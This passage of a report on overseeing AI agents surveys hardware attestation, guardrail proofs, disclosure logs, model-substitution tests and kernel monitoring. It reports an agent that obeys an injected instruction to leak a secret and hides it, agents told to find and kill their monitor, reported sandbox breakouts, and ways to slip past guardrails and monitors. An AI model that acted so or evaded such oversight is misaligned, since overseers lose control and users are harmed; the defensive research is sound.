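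A first request that needed every layer would therefore take nearly 26 seconds to attest, and later ones would take about a fifth of a second each because they reuse old measurements. Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement after validation, and it does not try to defend against a later compromise. If someone found a way to change the model in memory after it was measured, its stored digest would stay the same.

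Omega's policies can restrict which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how many times. The invoice company could write its €5,000 limit as a rule on the payment tool's amount and require a person's approval for anything larger. The orchestrator would enforce the rule outside the agent, whereas a line in the system prompt depends on the model following it. The user could also see from the final report which policy was in force.

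To test the policies, the researchers planted malicious instructions in an agent's input and gave it imitation tools. They used five kinds of attack with 20 user prompts each, and ran each test 10 times with the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The policies cut the success rate for each kind of attack from between 90% and 100% to zero, although for one kind this depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. Each check took about 40 milliseconds. Because the researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, the result shows that the enforcement works but not that an operator would think of the right rules in advance.

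The policies also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71% with the malicious instructions, and 81% with both the malicious instructions and the policies.

The team checked the design of the attestation exchange with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. The check confirmed that a user who accepts the final report has a result from a genuine Omega system, provided that the processor and GPU reports themselves are sound. The prototype lacked the design's privilege-level separation, and the team ran its tests without the measured start-up. The timings were therefore measured on partly finished software, and nobody has yet tested whether the separation between agents would hold.

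### Proof-of-Guardrail: proving one public part

Omega's evidence is useful only to someone who has reference values for the agent and its model, and many developers would rather keep their agents private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving a narrower claim, that a reply passed through a particular guardrail (a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls against safety rules). The guardrail is public, but the rest of the agent can stay secret.

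The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and starts it in a TEE, which measures it. Only then does the wrapper load the private agent. It passes the agent's inputs, replies and, where relevant, tool calls through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs a report with two values:

*m = digest of the wrapper program*

*d = H(x, r)*

where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the reply. The user works out the expected *m* from the published code, recalculates *d* from the messages that they sent and received, and checks the signature. The invoice company could use this to show the bank that a public rule on large payments had run, without revealing its system prompt.

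The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the model and a type of TEE that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the reply in another 100. The user's checks detected every change.

Running inside the TEE made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Signing the report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104), mainly because this type of TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. The cheaper server was very small, so the ratio would be lower for an agent that already needed a bigger one.

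Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful replies get past it. The paper's example is a financial news agent that carries a valid proof while giving users false advice.

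The private agent might also interfere with the wrapper. The TEE does not measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the protected area may be able to bypass the guardrail. The invoice agent's shell tool would create this risk. The researchers suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot run as code.

In the test setup, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The signed report therefore proves only that the wrapper sent the text to that service and acted on the answer. The user still has to trust the service to have run the right model.

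### Which companies does the overseer have to trust?

A signature on a hardware report leads back to an organisation's root certificate, possibly through other organisations. Spina and colleagues call this path a trust anchor and describe three types.

| Trust anchor | What happens | Whom the overseer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, silicon-rooted | The certificates lead straight back to the chip manufacturer | The manufacturer's certificates only |
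| Type B, provider-mediated | The cloud provider does part of the checking and usually returns a signed token | The manufacturer and the cloud provider |
| Type C, vendor-service-mediated | The chip manufacturer runs an online service that checks the report and issues the token | The manufacturer, both for its chips and for running the service |

One machine can mix types, for instance type A for the processor and type C for the GPU. The framework requires operators to disclose the type for each piece of evidence, but it does not rank the types, because the right choice depends on whom the overseer is worried about. The invoice company may be content to trust the cloud provider it chose, but the bank did not choose that provider and might accept only type A. Proof-of-Guardrail, in its tested form, could not satisfy such a bank, because AWS's software measures the code and AWS's certificates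 support the signature.

### What each overseer can see

In the framework by Spina and colleagues, most of the detailed evidence never leaves the TEE. The program that compares measurements with reference values runs inside the protected boundary or right beside it, and sends out only a signed verdict. This helps protect privacy, since raw evidence includes process lists and the layout of kernel memory. It also reduces the amount of data sent, because a thorough kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, far too much to send every round.

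The framework sets out what each of four overseers can see.

| Evidence | Cloud provider | Tenant who rents the machine | Operator of the application | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's hardware report | Full | Full | Full | Through the attested connection |
| Firmware version | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| GPU report | None | None | Full | Through the attested connection, if combined with the processor's |
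| Digest of the virtual machine image | None | Full | Full | None |
| Container digests, signatures and lists of components | None | None | Full | None |
| IMA record from start-up | None | Partial | Full | None |
| IMA record in service, process and network events, kernel checks | None | None | Full | None |
| Overall verdict | None | Signed verdict | Signed verdict | Through the attested connection or a status query |

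The invoice company is both tenant and operator, so it can see everything in the table. The bank can see about as much as an end user. It can confirm that it has reached a genuine TEE and ask for the current verdict, but it cannot inspect the container digests or the IMA record. There is one verdict per machine, so the bank gets the same verdict as the company. For the containers, a "pass" means only that they match what the company approved.

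The cloud provider's column is nearly empty because customers pay for confidential computing so that the provider cannot look inside their virtual machines. This design keeps invoices confidential and lets an agent prove to a distant user what software it is running. But it would leave a provider asked to look out for harmful agents on its servers with little to go on beyond hardware details and, presumably, the volume and destination of encrypted traffic.

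Agents also make the boundary harder to draw. Forough and colleagues note that protecting the model does not automatically protect an agent's memory, its tools or its messages to other agents, and they found no broadly established framework that joins these parts. The operator's full view in the table ends at its own machine, so it does not cover what the supplier tool does on the purchasing department's server.

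### A log of everything that leaves

Hiding the agent's data completely would make the agent nearly useless, because it has to send search terms to search engines and payment details to banks. The company that runs the service may also need some information to investigate failures or abuse. As a compromise, Shiina and colleagues propose CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside the TEE unless it first records exactly what it is about to send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

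CORDE uses two services in separate TEEs, one for the agent and its model and the other for the log. Before the agent calls an outside tool, the first service sends the proposed message to the log, and the message goes out only after the log confirms a permanent entry. CORDE counts everything the user types as the user's data, along with anything derived from it, such as a summary or a search query.

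The provider operates both services, so the design must stop it from hiding log entries. The log numbers each user's entries in order. When a user requests them, the log signs the latest number, *n*, together with the user's nonce, and the user checks that every entry from 1 to *n* is present and correctly signed. A dishonest provider might still run two logs and show the user the emptier one. To prevent this, each log has its own key pair. Before sending any data, the user learns over an attested connection which log the agent's service writes to, and later accepts only entries signed under that log's key.

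A staged leak demonstrates the purpose of the log. A user tells the agent a secret and asks it not to pass the secret on. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeys, then reports the opening hours without mentioning the leak. CORDE doesn't prevent the leak, but the log contains the outgoing request with the secret in it. The user can report the incident without repeating the secret. An investigating agent inside the TEE then reads the conversation and gives the provider an explanation that leaves the secret out. The explanation also goes into the log.

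The log added little delay in a test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents use imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Over 723 tasks, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The researchers compared all 13,402 tool requests that reached the outside servers with the log, and each had exactly one matching entry. One log could accept about 877 entries per second, which they estimate is enough for about 7,300 agents working at once. The model completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without the log, but this matters little for a test of delay and record-keeping.

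CORDE depends on the provider wanting to keep its users' trust. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will therefore not do anything users could notice. For example, the provider could record and send an encrypted message that only it can read, and the user would see the entry but not be able to understand it. Users also have to review the software themselves or rely on an auditor's review, and they rely on that software to check the GPU and the model's files. If enough of the log's servers fail at once, the log can become unreadable, but the user would see an error rather than a shortened list.

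The log fills part of the gap in the visibility table for an overseer. The affected user sees the content of every disclosure, while the provider sees only the entries addressed to it. An outside regulator gets nothing automatically, but a user can hand over entries, and the regulator can check their signatures without trusting the provider. In the invoice example, the log would contain every transfer request the agent sent to the bank, including the amount.

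### Common formats for the evidence

Each of these systems produces evidence in its own format, so a bank that dealt with 50 companies might have to support many formats. Two proposals from 2026 would give agents a common one.

The first is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE had contributed the specification. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop or support it. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in, the software, the policies applied, the classes of data involved and the tools used. The record is backed by hardware evidence and is meant to work across cloud providers.

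TRACE takes the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RFC 9334, its token format from the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standard, and its public log of records from another IETF draft. The Linux Foundation now governs the specification, and TII (2026) reports that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, hosts the technical work. Developers downloaded the reference software nearly 135,000 times in the ten weeks after its introduction in June 2026. The downloads suggest interest, but they don't show how many deployed agents produce TRACE records or how many overseers check them.

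OPAQUE's chief executive told reporters that wide adoption would let people prove what agents "actually did". That depends on how much the measured software records. A TRACE record could show that the approved invoice agent ran under the approved policy and used the payment tool, but hardware evidence cannot establish what happened in the outside world, such as whether the supplier really sent the invoice.

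The other proposal is the EAT profile for AI agents by Messous and colleagues. Its token identifies the model and software, and also has fields for the agent's owner, its training data, how long it keeps data, a digest of its policy on inputs, and the addresses it may call. For the invoice agent, the list of permitted addresses might contain only the model provider, the mail service, the supplier register and the bank. The overseer would need network or message records to check whether the agent kept to this list.

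Tokens can contain other tokens, which suits an agent whose parts have different owners. The company's platform could sign an outer token containing one from the agent's operator and another from the model's owner. A lead verifier checks the outer signature and sends the inner tokens to specialised verifiers. If any part fails, the whole attestation fails unless the deployment's policy allows otherwise.

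The profile is an early draft, and its security considerations section is empty apart from the heading. It has no specific field for the system prompt or the agent's tools, and mentions these only as possible future additions, so a verifier might not learn from the token that a €5,000 limit had been deleted from the prompt unless the company counted the prompt as part of its input policy. The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted as a standard, and the February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August 2026. An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang et al., 2025), covered claims about what an agent can do and has already expired.

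### Evidence for regulators

Regulators may be able to compel a company to hand over records that a business partner could only request. Forough and colleagues list six open problems for confidential computing, including alignment with the EU's AI Act and digital resilience rules for financial firms. In their view, someone still has to turn attestation evidence into records that an auditor can check.

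A legal right to see logs does not guarantee that they are true. To show a regulator months later which software produced the invoice agent's payment record, the company would need to have kept, along with the payments, the hardware reports and the nonces, certificates and reference values that applied at the time.

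## How can an overseer tell which model is answering?

The invoice agent's model runs on its provider's servers, so neither the company's file measurements nor its hardware reports cover it. The company receives only an API reply with text and a model name, and a reply from a cheaper model could look the same. For better evidence, an overseer can check the weights as a server loads them, ask for a signed receipt with each answer, or compare the answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. Most of the statistical tests work without the provider's cooperation, which the other two methods require.

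### Four meanings of "the model"

People use "the model" for at least four different things, and evidence about one of them may not cover the others.

| What people mean | What it consists of | What can change without altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the API reply | A label that the provider's software fills in | Everything else |
| Digest of the weight files | A fingerprint of the numbers that the model learned in training | How the server uses those numbers |
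| Serving set-up | The weights plus their precision, any adapters and the decoding settings | Whether a given request reached this server |
| Model behind one answer | Whatever computed the reply about a particular invoice | Nothing, but it is the hardest to prove |

Precision is the number of bits the server uses for each weight. Providers often *quantise* a model, rounding its weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. An adapter is a small extra file of weights that changes a model's behaviour. Decoding settings control how the server picks each word. One of these, temperature, determines how often it picks a less likely word.

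Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. At best, the models gave their family name and developer. They answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and accuracy fell sharply when a system prompt identified them as Meta's LLaMA. A published model card describes a model's training and intended use, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the deployed model is the one on the card.

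### Checking the weights when a server loads them

If the company ran an open-weight model (one whose weight files anyone can download), it could measure those files itself. However, Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 GB, and that hashing them at boot the way IMA hashes programs would take too long. At 2 GB per second, for instance, hashing 100 GB would take 50 seconds.

Their framework instead has the server verify the weights while decrypting them.

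1. The company encrypts the weight files before storing them. The encryption also produces tags, short values that depend on both the key and the contents.
2. When the server starts, a key service releases the decryption key only if the server passes attestation.
3. The server decrypts the files and recomputes the tags. If anyone has changed the files, the tags don't match and the decryption fails.
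4. The server records the resulting digest as evidence.

The server has to decrypt the files anyway, so the check adds little time. Spina and colleagues consider it as good as hashing, but that depends on who holds the key, because anyone with the key can encrypt different weights with valid tags. The recorded digest would reveal such a swap, and so would a manifest signed by the model's publisher, which is another of the framework's controls. The manifest covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units (tokens) that the model processes.

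An overseer also needs to know that the server acts on a mismatch. One way to ensure this is to build the approved digest into the program that loads the weights, and have that program stop if the files have any other digest. The image digest then covers the loader and the approved digest inside it. To load different weights, someone would have to alter the loader, which would change the image digest. The overseer can check a 100 GB model by comparing only the short image digest.

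This fails if the loader takes the approved digest from a source the evidence does not cover, such as an unmeasured settings file. In CORDE, the disclosure-log system described earlier, Shiina and colleagues attest both the container images and the commands that start them, so the evidence would include a digest given in a start command.

Even a reliable check at load time covers only what one server loaded. The server might later round the weights to fewer bits or apply an adapter, and a router in front of it might send some requests to another machine.

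### A signed receipt for each answer

A receipt ties the model to one particular answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for receipts that software inside a TEE signs after each request. If the invoice agent's provider issued them, the receipt for one invoice would contain

- a digest of the model's weights,
- digests of the request and the response,
- the TEE's measurements and a digest of its hardware report,
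- the time, a sequence number and, if the company sent one, a nonce.

Like a user of Proof-of-Guardrail, the company would recompute the message digests and check the signature. It would also compare the digest of the weights with the approved value. A gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a missing receipt, although the numbering restarts whenever the provider's software does.

The request and response digests cover the exact bytes sent over the network. If a gateway reformatted a message, the digests would differ even though the meaning was the same.

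A valid signature shows that the receipt came from a TEE only if the hardware report also includes the signing key, as in the defence against relay attacks. AIR leaves this check to each platform's own procedures. Even when the key is tied to the hardware, a receipt is only as reliable as the software that signs it. Tsyrulnikov warns that a malicious or badly configured program could sign digests of data that never passed through the model.

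AIR has no fields for precision, adapters or decoding settings, so the overseer would have to learn those from the measured software or from the request. AIR defines measurements for only two kinds of processor-based TEE, and attesting a large model would also require evidence from its GPU. A reference implementation exists, but the draft was an individual submission to the IETF and expired on 13 September 2026.

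Running models in TEEs probably doesn't slow them enough to deter providers. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 requests at a time, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with a single request. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier, because providers must choose to offer attestation and publish enough for customers to check it.

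### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

An overseer can check which model is answering without the provider's help by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the overseer has to compare how often each answer appears rather than single answers.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider is honest:

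*H₀: for every prompt x, P(answer | x) is the same for the service and the trusted copy.*

The overseer rejects H₀ if the samples differ more than chance would explain. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the provider is honest. The *detection rate*, or power, is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the provider has substituted a model.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, measures the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). As Cai and colleagues apply it, the statistic is

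*MMD² = E[k(t, t′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(t, s)]*

where *t* and *t′* are answers from the trusted copy, *s* and *s′* are answers from the service, E is an average, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a trusted answer and a service answer agree at only 15. Then MMD² is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about 20 and the result would be close to zero.

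To judge whether 10 is large, the overseer mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random and recalculates the value, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value of 10 or more, the overseer rejects H₀. This test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Cai and colleagues describe a provider that tries to avoid being caught by recognising well-known test questions, answering those with the genuine model and sending everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary chat messages and send each one to the service only once. For each message, they also obtain 100 answers from the trusted copy, score all 101 answers by how unusual their words are for that model, and note where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the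 ranks should be evenly spread over 100 messages, and the test measures how uneven they are.

### Why small shares are hard to detect

A provider can also substitute the model for only some requests. Let *a* be the share of requests that go to another model. The overseer then samples from a mixture,

*Q = (1 − a)P + aR*

where *P* is the claimed model's distribution and *R* is the substitute's. Suppose the overseer gives each answer a score, and the two models' average scores differ by *d*. In the mixture, the average moves by only *a × d*. Random variation in the average of *m* answers is about *σ/√m*, where *σ* is the spread of individual scores. To detect the shift reliably, the overseer needs

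*a × d ≥ z × σ/√m*, and therefore *m ≥ z²σ² / (a²d²)*

where *z* depends on the error rates that the overseer will accept. For 5% false alarms and 95% detection, *z* is about 3.3. If *d* equals *σ*, the overseer needs about 11 answers when the provider replaces the model completely, 1,080 when it replaces a tenth of the answers, and 108,000 when it replaces a hundredth. Reducing the share by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by a hundred.

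Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove that no test can escape this 1/*a*² growth when the two models' answers are similar enough. They also identify a useful exception. Sometimes the substitute produces answers that the claimed model almost never would, and then a single such answer can be enough. If a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are of this kind, the number of requests needed to see at least one with probability 1 − *δ* is

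*m = ln(1/δ) / (a × q)*

If a tenth of the traffic is substituted, *q* = 0.5 and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution, that comes to 60 requests. The number of requests now grows with 1/*a* instead of 1/*a*². But the chance of a false alarm over those 60 requests stays below 5% only if the claimed model produces such answers less than once in 1,200 times, and confirming that takes thousands of samples from the trusted copy.

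### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues look for these giveaway answers by asking models for random digits or strings. Models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases. They trained a classifier on 179 features of the output, such as how often each symbol appears and how long its runs are. To test it, they mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. With 80 requests and 30% of the answers replaced, they detected 85% of substitutions, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. If they had samples from the substitute model, they could also estimate the share of replaced answers to within about four percentage points.

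The 85% figure covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues left out the other 54 as too hard to separate, either because the models were close relatives or because the claimed model's answers were not distinctive. A provider trying to save money might well substitute a close relative of the claimed model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, work from ordinary prompts and responses. Their test has three steps.

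1. The overseer feeds each answer to its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising the words are, compared with what that model would typically write. The score *z* is the excess surprise divided by its standard deviation, so a typical answer has a score near zero.
2. It then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance out around zero. This removes most of the effect of unknown settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
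3. It counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest service would produce. In the experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The researchers checked for false alarms on 26 real services they classed as honest. They measured detection by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from a local copy.

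| Test | Requests to the service | What the provider substitutes | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 4-bit versions of three small models, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100% | 39–64% | 6–9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 8-bit versions of the same models, averaged in the same way | 5–13% | 6–9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80 | Another model, for 30% of requests | 85%, without the hardest pairs | 1.7% |
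| Mei and colleagues | 200 | A model from another family, for 10% of requests | 99–100% | At most 6.9% |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | A smaller or cheaper relative, for 10% of requests | 73–100% | At most 6.9% |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The previous release, for 10% of requests | 0–69% | At most 6.9% |

The experiments used different models and sampling methods, so the rows can't be used to rank the tests. They show that a few hundred requests can reveal a very different model even when it gives only a tenth of the answers, but that 8-bit versions and recent predecessors often go unnoticed. In one setting, Mei and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of the answers with those of the previous release, as served by its own developer. They detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with model equality testing, the detection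 rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when one answer in five came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

An agent's choice of tools may identify its underlying model better than its wording does. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that puts a model in fixed situations, records which tools it calls, and compares the frequencies using MMD. For the invoice agent, a situation might be an invoice from an unknown supplier, where one model usually checks the register and another emails the sender. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tried. That is a strong detection result, but it doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag an honest provider.

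### What counts as honest service?

An honest provider may run a model differently from the overseer's copy, for example by adding a system prompt. AgentProv's developers warn that such a prompt can cause text-based tests to flag the provider falsely. Mei and colleagues saw the same problem with a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged the service in 79% of runs with short answers and 99% of runs with long ones.

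Small technical differences can also cause a test to flag a model. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it every time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, and once they restored it, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared providers serving the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attribute to real differences in precision and low-level software. If H₀ requires identical distributions, nearly all such providers fail the test.

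Mei and colleagues therefore widen the null hypothesis. A provider counts as honest if its answers fit the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which differ in temperature, penalties for repeating words, default system prompt and precision. When they left the penalties out of these configurations, their test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of runs with short answers.

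Counting more configurations as honest raises the threshold for an alarm and so lowers the detection rate. Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD test and the rank test to the same set of configurations, and neither test then detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The tests' original designers might have adapted them better.

The choice of configurations also depends on what the overseer cares about. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed 8-bit version as a substitution, while Mei and colleagues accept both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Both positions are reasonable. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% against 78.2% for the original, a difference the invoice company would probably never notice. A regulator that had approved one exact version might still object. Before testing, an overseer should therefore write down which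 settings it accepts. Otherwise, a provider that fails can say its settings were legitimate.

### Recomputing an answer

Some APIs return not only the text but also the probability the model gave to each token, which lets the overseer check individual answers. The overseer can run the same prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compare the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check available without special hardware, because even small changes in the weights alter the probabilities.

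In theory, the same model should give identical token probabilities for the same prompt, but parallel arithmetic makes them vary slightly. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and that choice affects every later token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, and none of the outputs exactly matched those of their local copy. They also found small differences in the probabilities between two types of GPU and between two programs for running models.

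A recomputation check therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to allow this noise but narrow enough to detect a different model. An ordinary digest has no tolerance, because any change in the numbers alters it. Mei and colleagues cite three schemes, SVIP, TOPLOC and DiFR, for verifying a model's computations despite numerical noise when the provider cooperates. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, a kind of fingerprint that stays similar when its input changes slightly.

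Providers can also reduce the noise. Shiina and colleagues ran vLLM, a common program for serving models, with a setting that stops requests processed at the same time from affecting each other's results. They did this to keep users' data separate, but the setting would also make answers easier to recompute.

The main obstacle is access. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities, and the others returned only some. Recomputing also requires the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer and anyone it gives access to, such as an auditor, can do it.

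### Closed models and updates

Anyone buying a closed model through a reseller can use the developer's official API as the trusted copy. *KBF* (2026) describes one such test, which compares what the two services recall at the edge of the model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that raises them 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

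*Real Money, Fake Models*, a survey of unofficial resellers cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that about 46% of services failed a check of the model's identity. One service sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Some failures may be due to unusual settings rather than fraud, but probably not that one.

The invoice company buys directly from the developer, so it has no independent copy of the model to compare with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution (2026)* proposes using the reasoning summaries that some hosted models provide. It also notes that similar models can behave much alike, which limits any test based on outputs alone.

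The company can still save a set of answers when it approves the model and repeat the same prompts later. A clear difference would show that something has changed, but the cause might be a cheaper substitute, a new default system prompt or a legitimate update under the same name. Comparing a reseller with the official API avoids much of this ambiguity if the overseer samples both at the same time, because a legitimate update should appear in both. When the company uses the developer's own API, only a statement from the developer can establish the cause. Cai and colleagues recommend that providers publish exact model versions, including their numerical precision. The company could then collect new reference answers after each announced update and investigate any unannounced change.

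Such an investigation would sometimes be unnecessary, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly, would raise two or three false alarms a year. The trouble Mei and colleagues had with previous releases suggests that a small unannounced update could also go unnoticed.

### Which method suits which overseer?

The choice depends on who holds the weights and whether the provider cooperates.

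| Overseer | Most useful method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company running an open-weight model itself | Check the weights at load, with the approved digest built into the loader | Adapters and changes in memory after loading |
| A company renting an open-weight model | Compare samples with its own copy, and recompute answers if the provider returns probabilities | Small shares, 8-bit versions and close relatives |
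| A company buying a closed model through a reseller | Compare samples with the official API | Whether the official service itself is as described |
| A company buying a closed model from its developer | Compare with its own earlier samples, and ask for receipts | Why the answers changed |
| A business partner, such as the bank | Receipts that the company passes on, with the hardware evidence | Requests for which it gets no receipt |
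| An auditor or regulator | Stored receipts, or access to the weights to recompute answers | Requests that nobody recorded |

The bank has the fewest options. It can't send test prompts because it has no account with the model provider. A statistical result from the company would cover a batch of answers, not the specific one that led to a €4,800 transfer. To connect that payment to a model, the bank would need a receipt for the answer or a recomputation of it.

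## What can the host see of an agent's actions?

A host can record which files an agent's processes open, which programs they start and which addresses they contact. This record captures behaviour that checks of files and models miss. The agent can't easily avoid the recording, but the record is low-level and rarely shows the purpose of an action.

### System calls and eBPF

To open a file or reach the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Any command the model writes for the shell tool needs system calls to have an effect outside its own process. Six system calls cover much of what the invoice agent does.

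| System call | What the program asks for | What a monitor might record |
|---|---|---|
| openat | Open a file | The runtime opened a scanned invoice |
| read | Read from a file or connection | It read 84,000 bytes |
| write | Write to a file or connection | It wrote 2,100 bytes |
| connect | Open a network connection | It connected to the bank's address |
| sendto | Send data over the network | It sent 2,000 bytes |
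| execve | Start a program | The shell started a text-recognition program |

Linux has a facility called eBPF for running small programs inside the kernel when such events occur. It was first designed to filter network packets, according to *AgentSight* (2025), which describes an eBPF monitor for agents.

1. An administrator loads a small program and attaches it to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the start of openat.
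2. The kernel checks the program before accepting it, and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory safely.
3. When any process on the machine makes that call, the program runs. It looks up the process in a list of the agent's processes and stops if the process isn't there.
4. Otherwise it writes a record to a buffer, and a collector program outside the kernel reads the records from it.

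Another hook adds to the list every child that a listed process starts, so a script that the model launches through the shell tool is observed from its first instruction, even if the agent runtime logs nothing about it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows data through files. Its monitor marks each file that an agent's process writes, and then marks any process that later reads it. In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of events from one process to another through a file. The application's own trace did not contain that chain.

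The choice of hook affects how far an overseer can rely on a record. A hook at the start of a call records a request that may fail, so Cui and colleagues use hooks at the end of file operations to confirm that the operations succeeded. The file path may also still be in the program's own memory when the call starts, where the program could change it after the monitor has read it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking risky operations at deeper hooks, which receive the kernel's own copy of the arguments.

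Programs usually encrypt their traffic before it reaches the kernel, but a monitor can hook the encryption library and copy the text first. Kashyap and colleagues use this method to read the user's task. It doesn't work for programs with built-in encryption code, as those written in Go often have.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor inside the agent runtime sees the name and arguments of each tool call, so it can distinguish a payment from an email. But it doesn't see what programs launched by the shell tool do on their own, and an intruder who takes over the runtime can switch it off or make it send false reports.

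A monitor in the kernel is much harder to evade. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, rates the bypass risk of kernel monitoring as the lowest of the architectures it compares. To bypass the monitor, an intruder would have to break into the kernel or run the agent somewhere else. AARM also warns that the monitor detects system calls such as connect and write, rather than actions such as "send email", and cannot determine whether an action fits what the user wanted. The specification therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop and says vendors should not claim compliance based on it alone.

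Kashyap and colleagues tested whether agents could disable their monitor, Argus, which runs partly in the kernel and partly as a separate user outside the agent's process tree. In 15 scenarios, planted instructions told the agent to list the running processes, find the monitor and kill it. None of the four models tested succeeded. Argus flagged between 9 and 15 of the 15 attempts, depending on the model, and kept running even when it did not flag an attempt.

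An intruder who controls the kernel can still remove the monitor or falsify its records. Putting the monitor on separate hardware protects it from that intruder.

| Position | What the monitor sees | What it is protected from | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent runtime | Tool calls and their arguments | Little beyond the model's own mistakes | Takeover of the runtime, or commands that bypass it |
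| In the kernel | System calls by all the agent's processes | Takeover of the runtime or its child processes | Takeover of the kernel |
| On separate hardware | Network traffic and the host's memory | Takeover of the host, including its kernel | Traffic on another route, or memory arranged to mislead it |

### NVIDIA Sentry

NVIDIA (2026) announced a design of this last kind in September, after several AI laboratories had reported agents breaking out of their test environments. The platform's open-source runtime, OpenShell, keeps the agent in a sandbox on the server's main processor. The other part, Sentry, monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a separate programmable processor that handles networking, storage and security.

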